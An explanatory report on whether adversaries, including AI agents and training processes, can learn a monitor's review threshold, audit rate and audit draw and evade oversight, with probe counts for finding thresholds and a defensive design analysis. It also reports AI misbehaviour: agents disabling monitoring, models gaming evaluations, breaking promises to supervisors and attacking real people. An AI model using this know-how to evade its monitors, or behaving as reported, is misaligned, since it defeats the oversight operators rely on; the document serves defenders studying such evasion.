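# Whether an adversary can learn the oversight policy of an AI monitor and exploit it

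## What an oversight policy is and what there is to learn about it

An AI monitor is an automated system that scores actions for signs of misconduct. The actions may come from people, such as the customers of an online service, or from AI agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf. The monitor rarely makes the final decision. It sends some of the actions to human reviewers, which is called escalation, and the reviewers decide whether each one is a violation, meaning an action that the monitoring and review are meant to prevent or catch. The oversight policy is the full rule that determines which actions a human reviews and what follows from the review, such as a warning, a closed account or an agent being switched off.

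Any oversight rule applied for long enough leaves a pattern, and an adversary that works out the pattern can keep its misconduct where nobody checks. Tax offices, banks and environmental inspectors knew about this problem long before AI monitoring existed. Its severity depends on which part of the policy the adversary has learned and what kind of adversary it is.

### Why there has to be a rule

Monitors often express suspicion as a number. One monitor prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on using weaker AI models to watch stronger ones, calls for a score from 0 (nothing suspicious) to 100 (probably malicious). Another prompt in the paper gives the monitor a reason to flag selectively: "Human attention is limited, so flagging every conversation is not an option."

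To decide which actions a human reviews, somebody has to pick a threshold, θ, for the monitor's risk scores. Under the rule in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), an action *a* with risk score *s(a)* goes ahead without review if *s(a)* < θ and otherwise waits for a human. Lowering θ catches more harmful actions but gives reviewers more to read. The review budget is the number of actions that reviewers can examine in a given period, and at the large AI developers it is tiny compared with the total number of actions.

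*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses company disclosures to calculate how small a share of AI activity gets reviewed. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, after more software has sorted them. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the internal runs of coding agents went to review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response, from probes on a model's internal activations up to automated investigation. In a system like that, the "threshold" is the combined effect of several filters, but this hardly matters to an adversary, which only needs to know whether a person ends up looking.

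When more cases come in than reviewers can read, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, suggests slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. It also suggests leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy, so that people can focus on actions that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar. All of these measures have drawbacks, and the easier alternative is to raise the threshold for human review. Doing nothing is worse. Pistillo and colleagues point out that if an incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers handling 50 a week would need nearly two years to clear them.

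More reading helps only up to a point. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain workload and then gets worse with every further case. With a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The general pattern is more informative than the percentages, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve without measuring it on people, and the test set was 125 hand-labelled actions, many picked for difficulty.

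The simulation highlights an easily forgotten quantity, the detection probability *d*, which is the chance that a reviewer who examines a violation recognises it. For AI oversight, *d* is largely unknown. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted known failures to see what automated monitors miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. Anthropic said in its February 2026 *Risk Report* that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expected the investigations to catch blatant cases but thought they might miss subtle ones.

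### An example in numbers

Take an AI service whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day. A monitor scores each one from 0 to 1. Reviewers can read 500 actions a day, and the threshold sends them 400. That is targeted review, the review of actions chosen for their score or some other visible feature. The remaining 100 reviews go to random audits, for which chance alone picks the actions, here from the 99,600 that scored below the threshold. The audit rate *p*, the probability that a given one of these actions gets an audit, is 100/99,600, or about 0.1%. Assume that *d* is 0.8 for every review. (Given the state of the evidence, this is a guess, and perhaps a kind one.)

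| Where the action falls | Actions a day | Reviews a day | Chance of review | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 400 | 400 | 100% | 80% |
| Below the threshold | 99,600 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.08% |

The bottom right-hand figure is *p* × *d*, or one violation caught in every 1,245, which is far lower than the 80% above it. But the fifth of its budget that the service spends there keeps the figure above zero. If all 500 reviews went to the highest scores, anyone who had located the threshold could stay below it indefinitely with no risk from review.

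### The threshold, the audit rate and the audit draw

An adversary who knows the threshold can try to keep violations below it. In the example, moving a violation from just above the threshold to just below it cuts the chance of getting caught by a factor of about a thousand. But knowing the threshold is of little use to an adversary who cannot predict how the monitor will score an action. The adversary needs a working sense of which actions people look at, and can have that without knowing that the cut-off is 0.93 or that there is a score at all. Some violations are also hard to carry out in a form that scores low, and an adversary confined to those gains much less from knowing the threshold.

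An adversary who learns the audit rate can calculate the average loss from a violation below the threshold, but can't use the rate to find a place where violations go unchecked. At 0.08% per attempt, somebody who needs to succeed once can ignore the risk. Somebody who needs 1,245 successes has a 63% chance of being detected at least once, and if one detection ends the scheme, the rate may be enough to deter them. Deterrence means preventing violations by making their expected loss exceed their expected gain. The inspection game, the standard model of an inspector and a party tempted to cheat, formalises this comparison. Knowledge of a low rate encourages violations, but if the rate is high enough to deter, the defender wants adversaries to know it, since those who underestimate it will commit the violation anyway.

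The audit draw is the chance outcome that decides whether a particular action gets audited. If an agent learns the draw before it acts, the audit rate doesn't matter. Suppose the service hired enough people to audit half of everything below the threshold, raising *p* to 0.5 and the chance of catching a violation there to 40%. An agent that could see the draw would wait for an action that won't be audited and run no risk. Audits would keep finding nothing, because every violation would be in the unaudited half, and the defender might take this as proof that the agents were behaving. Any information about the draw that reaches the agent before it acts is leakage, and even a small hint helps an agent that can wait.

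Knowledge of the draw does go out of date quickly. If the draws are independent, knowing today's outcome for one action doesn't help predict the next, whereas a threshold, once found, stays useful until the defender moves it. The defender can't move it freely, because in the example about 400 actions a day have to exceed it, and a much lower threshold would send the reviewers more actions than they could handle.

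### Who does the learning

The most familiar adversary is an outside user, a person or group that wants something the service forbids. Outside users see little of how the oversight works, but they do see its consequences, such as a refusal, a delay or a closed account. They can try again, sometimes under another name, and share what they learn with each other. They can also lose money, access or their liberty, so deterrence in the ordinary sense applies to them.

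An AI agent that reasons about oversight may work inside the organisation that monitors it, with access to code, logs and documents that describe the monitor. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and research showing that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Recognising a test is a somewhat different skill from recognising which actions will be reviewed. Tests tend to contain clues, such as an artificial task or an implausible file, but when actions are selected for review properly at random, no clue reveals which ones will be selected. Still, a model that considers whether it is being watched has taken the first step towards learning the oversight policy. It is much less clear what would count as a punishment for such an agent than for a person.

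Training can also exploit an oversight policy without any reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. Suppose the developer subtracts points whenever a reviewer confirms a violation, with the review rates in the example. A violation above the threshold is then penalised 80 times in 100, and one below it 8 times in 10,000. If violations help with the task at all, for instance by saving a step, training will tend to make the first kind rarer and the second more common. The finished model behaves as if it had learned the threshold, even though nothing in the process represented a threshold and a search for bad intentions would find none. OpenAI's account of its monitoring discusses how to monitor agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion", so the company evidently considers this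 a current problem.

The difference between these adversaries matters for defence. Keeping documents confidential may slow down an outside user or an agent that reads them, but it does nothing against a training process, which responds only to what the policy rewarded and penalised. A training process can exploit the audit draw only if the model's input contains information about the draw.

### The system and the key

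Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set the rule that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more bluntly: "the enemy knows the system". The rule is about design and does not require anyone to publish how a system works. Many people build and run a system, and it stays in service for years, so its workings tend to get out and are expensive to replace when they do, whereas a key is short and its owner can change it quickly.

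In an oversight policy, the monitor, the threshold and the audit rate are part of the system, and the random audit draw is the secret key. The threshold would make a poor key because every review with visible consequences reveals a little about where it lies, and the budget limits where the defender can move it next. A random draw takes almost no effort, and the defender can make a new one for every action.

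By Kerckhoffs's principle, the service in the example should be judged by the 0.08% in the table, which is the figure for a violator who knows the system and can make the violation score low. The 80% figure applies to violators who do not know where the threshold is or cannot get under it. Keeping the threshold secret may add some protection, though how much is disputed, and a design that is acceptable only at 80% depends on that secrecy.

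The analogy is limited because a good cipher with a secret key protects nearly everything, while a secret audit draw protects only as much as the audit rate allows. At a rate of 0.08%, even a perfectly secret draw leaves 99.92% of cases unaudited.

### Moving first

If the adversary knows the system, the defender effectively moves first. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after a 1934 model in which a dominant firm acts and a smaller rival responds. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) describes how to solve one. The leader works out how the follower would best respond to each of the leader's possible moves, then picks the move that leaves the leader best off after that response.

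Blocki, Christin and colleagues, in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, applied the idea to organisations such as hospitals, whose staff may look at records they have no business reading. The defender has *k* inspection resources and *n* possible violations to inspect, with *k* smaller than *n*. It chooses a probability *p*ᵢ of auditing each target *i*, together with a level of punishment *x*. The adversary then attacks the target that offers it the highest expected payoff,

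*p*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*U*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is what the attack brings in if an audit finds it and *U*ᵢ what it brings in otherwise. To find its best policy, the defender supposes in turn that each target is the one the adversary will choose, computes the best probabilities and punishment consistent with that choice, and keeps the best of the *n* answers. It cannot simply set *x* as high as possible, because the model charges it for severity, for example through the fearful workplace that harsh penalties create. The model also treats every audit of an attacked target as a detection, so a reviewer who recognises only 80% of violations would weaken each *p*ᵢ accordingly.

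The adversary in this model knows all the probabilities but not which targets the auditors will visit, which is Kerckhoffs's division again. This is also why moving first need not be a disadvantage. A defender who announces probabilities reveals only how likely each action is to be read, whereas one who announced a fixed list would tell the adversary exactly which actions to avoid.

All this assumes commitment, which means fixing an audit policy in advance and keeping to it even when audits find nothing. In the example, if ten violations a day slip in below the threshold, the 100 random audits will catch one about every 125 days. After four months without a catch, there will seem to be a very strong case for moving those 100 reviews to the high-scoring pile, where reviewers do find violations. Once the service moves them, it has no chance of catching a violation below the threshold. An outside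 user or a reasoning agent has to notice or guess the change before exploiting it, but the change affects a training process directly because violations below the threshold are no longer penalized.

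## Estimating how quickly the policy can be learned

An adversary can learn an oversight policy only from what it observes, so a defender can estimate the learning time before anyone attacks. The defender needs to know how many observations it takes to locate the threshold or measure the audit rate, and how many observations the adversary can collect per day. The defender can calculate the first number fairly reliably. The second depends on the system, and estimating it starts with listing what the system reveals.

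### What the system gives away

For an AI service, the inventory will usually contain:

- Published rules, such as usage policies and technical reports. If these state the audit rate or name the actions that people review, the adversary needs no observations at all.
- Blocks and refusals. They come at once and concern one particular action, which makes them very informative.
- Delays. If an ordinary action takes a second and one that waits for a human takes an hour, the delay gives the review away even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.
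- Warnings and closed accounts. These tend to follow only when a reviewer confirms a violation, perhaps days later, and the user may not know which action was responsible.
- Rewards in training. If the developer penalises confirmed violations, the training process receives a signal about the policy with every attempt.

For each item, the defender should note who sees it, how soon, whether they can connect it to a particular action, and whether it follows every review or only those that find a violation. In the example service, a visible delay would expose all 500 reviews a day, while closed accounts would expose only the confirmed violations. An outsider learns nothing from a review that finds no violation and causes no delay, unless logs or timing reveal which actions were drawn for review.

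### Seven responses for a fixed threshold

A yes-or-no response, such as a block or the absence of one, carries at most one bit of information. That is enough to halve the range in which the threshold could lie. If the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1, seven responses can narrow the range to 1/128, which is less than 0.01. In general the number is

⌈log₂(*R*/*η*)⌉,

where *R* is the width of the starting range, *η* is the desired precision and the brackets mean rounding up. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give this formula and note that no other method has a better worst case. Extra precision is cheap, since three more responses bring the range below 0.001.

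The figure of seven assumes that the threshold stays fixed, that every response is correct and visible, and that the adversary can produce an action with any score it wants. Allowing some incorrect responses slows the adversary less than a defender might hope. A response that is sometimes wrong carries less than one bit of information, and the most it can carry on average is called the capacity, *C*. A noisy search for one of *n* positions then takes roughly log₂(*n*)/*C* responses, the benchmark in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023). For 100 positions, the adversary needs about 13 responses if each is right 90% of the time, 35 at 75%, and 230 at 60%.

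Noise strong enough to slow the search usefully would make most enforcement unworkable, because no service can tolerate blocking the wrong actions 40% of the time. Reviewers' mistakes add less noise than that. Suppose the only visible consequence in the example is a closed account, which follows 80% of violations above the threshold and 0.08% of those below it. The capacity is then about 0.6 bits, and the search takes about 11 responses instead of seven.

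### When the adversary cannot choose its score

The assumption that the adversary can produce any score it wants is much shakier. A monitor's score depends on many features of an action at once, and the adversary wants a low score without giving up what made the action worth doing. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines this problem precisely. The adversary faces a classifier, a program that labels each item as malicious or harmless. The adversary knows which features the classifier uses, can submit any item and see its label, and starts with one malicious item and one harmless item. Changes to its preferred item have a cost. It has to find an item that the classifier labels harmless at close to the lowest possible cost, using a number of queries that doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

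Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can efficiently find a low-cost way to evade a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous, the adversary can get as close to the lowest cost as it likes. If they are simply present or absent, finding out whether a particular feature matters can be computationally intractable, but when all changes cost the same, the adversary can still evade the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes. These guarantees don't hold for all classifiers, and against some the adversary must rely on a lucky guess or an exponential search.

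Lowd and Meek also tested the idea on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the simulated spammer could use, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. More than half the time, the disguised message was within 17% of the optimum. Between a sixth and just over a quarter of runs, depending on the filter, failed at the outset because the spammer never found a feature that changed the label. A defender shouldn't treat 9,000 queries as a safe minimum, because Lowd and Meek designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse and expected domain knowledge to reduce the number of queries significantly.

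Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to classifiers for which either the malicious or the harmless items form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Their adversary doesn't have to reconstruct the classifier. It only has to find one item that passes and differs little from the item it most wants to get through. When the malicious region is convex, the adversary needs at least one query per feature in the worst case. If the difference between items is measured by adding up the differences in each feature, it doesn't need vastly more than that. If the difference is measured as straight-line distance, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. With 100 features, their bound gives at least 1.3 million queries to find an item within twice the smallest possible distance, and about 10³⁷ to find one within 10% of the smallest distance.

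These numbers describe the hardest classifier in a family, and a particular monitor may be far easier to learn. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) shows that if a defender can efficiently learn a classification rule from data, an attacker who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently learn a copy of it. However, the copy's accuracy is averaged over ordinary traffic, which makes it a poor measure when reviews are rare. In the example service, guessing that no action is ever reviewed is right for 99.5% of actions but gives the attacker no information about the threshold. A copy has to be considerably more accurate than that to be useful.

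Vorobeychik and Li also looked at a defender who switches at random between two classifiers. The best copy then has an error of

Δ × min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₁),

where Δ is the share of items on which the two classifiers disagree and *p*₁ is the probability of using the first. If they disagree on 10% of items and the defender tosses a fair coin, the attacker's copy is wrong 5% of the time. In their spam experiments this advantage faded as the training data grew, since two well-trained classifiers mostly agree. Alternating between two good monitors therefore hides rather little.

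None of these bounds carries over directly to a language model that reads transcripts, because such a model has no short list of known features. Nelson and colleagues mention further obstacles for a real adversary. Responses may be noisy or only partly visible, and every query has to be a real object, such as an email, not just a mathematical point. For a defender, the safest reading is that an adversary with full control of its score needs seven responses, and one without it may realistically need thousands.

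### Measuring an audit rate

An audit rate takes longer to learn than a threshold, because each observation of a chance event says little about its probability. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *E* at 95% confidence, an observer needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*²

independent observations. For a service that audits one action in eight, or 12.5%, a margin of 2 percentage points takes about 1,050 observations. The example service audits only 0.1% of actions below the threshold, and measuring that to within 0.05 points takes about 15,000.

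An adversary may not need to know the exact audit rate. About 300 observations with no audits are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. But the adversary must be able to see the audits. If it can tell that an audit happened only when a violation is detected, it must commit violations to learn anything. At an audit rate of 12.5% and a detection probability of 0.8, reviewers would catch about 105 of 1,050 violations.

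People act on rough estimates long before these sample sizes, as a field trial in Chile suggests. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied a ban on selling hake during September, when the fish reproduce. Government inspectors visited randomly chosen markets while surveyors posing as shoppers checked whether the fish was still on sale. In the accompanying model, a vendor who has received *Y* visits in *n* days puts the chance of a visit at

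(*α*₀ + *Y*)/(*α*₀ + *α*₁ + *n*),

where *α*₀ and *α*₁ describe the vendor's initial guess and how firmly the vendor holds it. A vendor who starts out expecting a visit every tenth day (*α*₀ = 1, *α*₁ = 9) and then sees none for 20 days will put the chance at 1 in 30.

Predictable schedules worked less well than unpredictable ones. An earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), estimated that unpredictable visits cut one measure of illegal sales by 24 percentage points and predictable visits by 9, though the smaller effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. More surprisingly, frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this to vendors learning from each visit what inspectors overlooked, such as fish hidden from plain view. The study covers one product in one country, but it suggests adding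 reviewers' habits to the inventory, because an adversary that watches reviews is also learning about *d*.

### Past draws and the next one

If draws are independent and the next one is hidden, observing past draws does not help the adversary predict it, however many it has seen. After 1,050 observations, the adversary knows the audit rate, but the next action still has a 12.5% chance of being audited.

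Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, built a defence for computer security alerts on this basis. Their attacker knows the defender's randomised policy, the current alerts and all past inspections, but acts before the defender chooses what to inspect next. Randomising helps only if the attacker can't see each draw before acting. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that otherwise the defender's result would be an average over fixed arrangements, and an average can't beat the best of them.

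Audit decisions can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. If the example service picks exactly 100 audits a day and an adversary can count them as they occur, it knows after the hundredth that there will be no more that day. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) describes the same weakness in patrol schedules. If a defender switches at random among only a few schedules, seeing whether one place has a guard can reveal for certain that another place has none. An AI service can avoid this by making a separate random decision for every action, though the daily number of audits will then vary.

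### Attackers who can watch only for a while

An, Kempe and colleagues argued in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* that a defender should exploit the fact that attackers see only part of a random policy. In their game-theoretic model, the attacker watches a few rounds of a random defence, such as the placement of checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, updates its beliefs and then picks a target. Watching for longer delays the attack and raises the risk of discovery, so attackers usually act on partial knowledge.

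In one set of simulations, defenders who knew how many rounds the attacker would watch did much better than defenders who assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge. When the attacker watched five rounds, assuming perfect knowledge lowered the defender's payoff by about 36 points, in games with payoffs between −100 and 100. Assuming ten rounds lowered it by 8 points and assuming one round lowered it by 23, so a moderate overestimate was better than an underestimate. Watching longer did not always help the attacker. In one small example, the defender's expected loss fell from 0.497 to 0.469 when the attacker watched two rounds instead of one.

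These gains depend on the defender knowing what the attacker believes at the start. In the main simulations, the attacker began with a fairly strong belief that the defender guarded every target equally, and the defender planned around that belief. The advantage was smaller when the attacker began with a more accurate belief. The operator of an AI service would probably not know what an unidentified adversary believes.

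*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) defends the simpler approach of planning for a fully informed attacker in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the attacker sees *k* rounds and the defender has *m* resources that each cover at most *d*ₘ targets, the defender gives up at most on the order of √(ln(*m* *d*ₘ *k*)/*k*) by planning this way, however many targets there are. With payoffs from −1 to 1 and 100 audits per round, the constants in the proof limit this loss to about 0.07 after 10,000 rounds, but only to about 0.6 after 100 rounds, which is a weak guarantee. The defender gives up only extra payoff, because in a zero-sum game its plan does at least as well against a poorly informed attacker as against the fully informed one it planned for.

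The result fails outside zero-sum games, and Blum and colleagues point out that the simulated games of An and colleagues were not zero-sum. AI oversight probably isn't zero-sum either, since closing an account may hurt a user far more than it benefits the service. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that the extra advantage a defender gets when an observer has few samples disappears as the samples accumulate. It also finds that both sides can benefit from making the policy easier to learn when samples are limited, which fits the earlier point about deterrence. Planning for an informed adversary looks like the better default for an AI service that runs for months.

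All of these models assume that each observation shows the attacker the whole arrangement for a round. This makes the policy easier to learn than it would be for an outside user, who normally sees only what happens to their own actions.

### The price of a probe

A probe is an action that an adversary takes to learn from the response. The counts so far assume that probes carry no risk, but a flagged probe may lead to a closed account. If each flagged probe ends access with probability 0.8, the adversary has a 20% chance of keeping access after one, 4% after two and 0.8% after three. A seven-probe search for a threshold that could lie anywhere is flagged three or four times on average, so an outsider with a single account will rarely finish it.

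This protection is weaker than it looks, because an adversary can replace flagged probes with a larger number of unflagged ones. A search that needs only one flagged probe has a 20% chance of surviving. The adversary is also at risk only from probes that reviewers treat as violations. When harmless actions with high scores trigger a visible block or delay, the adversary can learn from these false alarms without that risk, so the defender should include them in the inventory.

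Delayed responses lengthen the search. If each response takes a week and the adversary has to wait for it before choosing the next probe, seven probes take seven weeks. In that time the defender may have retrained the monitor or moved the threshold. It is less clear how much of what the adversary learned would still apply after such a change, and Lowd and Meek left this as an open question. A change helps only if it comes faster than the adversary can relearn the policy, and a small shift in the threshold does little against an adversary that keeps a margin.

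The defender can also adapt from round to round without needing to keep its method secret. In *Regret Minimizing Audits*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues designed a mechanism for hospital audits, assuming that the adversary knows the mechanism and adjusts to it. The mechanism chooses at random among ways of dividing the audit budget, favoring those that have worked well. Its average loss approaches that of the best fixed division in hindsight, and the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

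### Many accounts, many copies

The 0.8% survival figure applies to an adversary with one account. An adversary with a supply of accounts loses 0.8 of an account per flagged probe on average, so a search with three or four flagged probes loses about three accounts. That is no deterrent if new accounts are free. But probes spread across many accounts may still be detected. A critical review, also called *Adversarial Learning* (2017), examined a method for copying a classifier with perhaps ten thousand randomly generated queries. It argues that even if each automated account sent only ten queries, they would look so unlike normal use that a defender should easily detect them.

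Copies of one AI model raise the same problem inside an organisation. If the copies share a memory, a message channel or readable logs, what one copy learns is available to all of them, and switching that copy off does not erase it. An adversary that could see the outcome of every action below the example service's threshold would collect 15,000 observations in under four hours. Without sharing, 1,050 observations spread over 1,000 copies give each copy about one, which is too few to be useful. Later training on the copies' transcripts could still combine the observations.

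Training pools the results of every attempt, and probing carries no risk because a penalised attempt is followed by another. The example's penalty rates on either side of the threshold differ so much that a handful of attempts would reveal the gap. Experiments are needed to show whether AI models actually learn such patterns, but a defender can't count on probing being too slow or too risky for them to do so.

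The estimate should therefore treat a group that pools its observations as a single adversary. The learning time in days is the number in the last column below divided by the number of observations the group can collect per day.

| What the adversary learns | From what feedback | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed threshold, to within 0.01 | A visible response that is always right, with full control of the score | 7 |
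| The same threshold | Closed accounts, when reviewers catch 80% of violations above it | About 11 |
| The same threshold | A response that is right 60% of the time | About 230 |
| A cheap way past a linear spam filter | Blocked or delivered messages, in the tests by Lowd and Meek | Median 9,000 to 261,000 |
| That the audit rate is below 1% | Visible audits, none of which occur | About 300 |
| An audit rate of 12.5%, to within 2 points | Visible audits | About 1,050 |
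| An audit rate of 0.1%, to within 0.05 points | Visible audits | About 15,000 |
| The next audit draw | Past draws, if draws are independent and hidden | No number is enough |

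## Judging whether an AI model would learn and use the policy

The number of observations needed to learn a policy matters only if the AI model uses them. A model might have thousands of actions blocked or delayed without connecting this to its own conduct. To judge a particular model, a defender has to find out whether it represents the oversight, whether that representation changes its behavior, and whether the representation is accurate enough for the model to gain from violations.

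A model can exploit the policy without knowing it perfectly. Suppose a model in the example service aims all its violations below the threshold, but one in ten lands above it by mistake. Reviewers would catch about 8% of its violations, a hundred times the 0.08% they would catch if it never misjudged. If the penalty for a caught violation is ten times the gain from a violation, the model still gains on average. Its average gain falls to zero at about one misjudgement in eight.

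### Reasoning about what gets checked

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the simplest evidence that a model represents oversight is that it mentions oversight in that reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game. A model can metagame without knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and without being right about how anyone checks it. For example, a model is metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying, even if there is no monitor.

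One study examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. It tested successive versions of the model on scenarios that offer a chance to misbehave and on hard engineering tasks. An automated monitor read the written reasoning and judged whether each sample contained metagaming. The share of samples with metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Explicit remarks that a scenario looked like a test of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the misbehaviour scenarios, although this stretch of training had included no such scenarios. Such remarks stayed at zero on the engineering tasks.

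In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter. In another scenario, the model learns that a high quiz score will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to underperform. Remarks about the evaluation became more common over training in this version, but not in a version where a low score would block deployment.

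Although the model reasoned more about oversight, its misconduct rose or stayed about as high as before in many of the scenarios. It also searched its surroundings more often for a grader, the program it assumed would score its work.

The later alignment training had mixed results. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely fell, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% in the released o3. On the quiz, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model was metagaming less or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

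Counts of written remarks are also unreliable because the words used for oversight can change. During training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly came to refer to outside oversight, and the researchers noticed only after reading many transcripts by hand. Models represent some things without writing them down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations that found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

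### Changing the belief and watching the behaviour

A model's explanation of an action may have little to do with why it acted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the cybersecurity test it was taking. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A defender who trusted the model's written belief that its targets were simulated would have misunderstood its behaviour.

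Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking, their term for how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. To change that belief, they trained models on thousands of fictional articles, memos and style guides that described what the grader liked. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and respond to that. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor in deployment, although their experiments concern graders in training.

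Each measurement needs two copies of a model. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other copy learns the reverse. The researchers included the conflict because, in a pilot with only one stated preference, models tended to assume that everybody else shared it. If *r*₁ is the share of answers with double quotation marks from the first copy and *r*₂ the share from the second, the measure is

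Δ = ln(*r*₁/(1 − *r*₁)) − ln(*r*₂/(1 − *r*₂)).

A positive Δ means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure usable when one style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers built three models, one loyal to graders, one to users and one to OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the loyalty correctly in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests.

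They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from the o3 run, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership or, as a control, fictional EU law. The checkpoints' preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

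The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so Δ grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 between the two checkpoints.

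The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. The large change therefore came from the belief that honesty would earn reward, which made the model behave much better. This suggests that checks can influence such a model, which helps a defender, but the good behaviour may last only as long as the model believes somebody is checking.

Training a model to cheat on tests made it more sensitive to the grader. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the o3 result on published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3. This was one person's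 project on a training course, but it is a reason to test each model separately.

The size of the effect in current commercial models is unclear. During its safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activations and, in 43% of transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how much the choices changed or whether they changed for the better.

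The experiments by Højmark and colleagues also don't test whether a model can work out an oversight policy for itself. The researchers gave each model the rule in documents, whereas an adversary facing a real policy would usually have to infer it from blocks, delays and penalties.

### Which strategies training spreads

It may seem odd that training on code and mathematics should produce a habit of thinking about graders. Evolutionary biology offers a way to analyse it. The Price equation describes how a trait spreads through a population, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, a trait's frequency changes in proportion to its covariance with reward. For a trait that each attempt either has or lacks, the covariance is

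*q*(1 − *q*)(*r*₊ − *r*₋),

where *q* is the share of attempts with the trait, and *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the average rewards with and without it.

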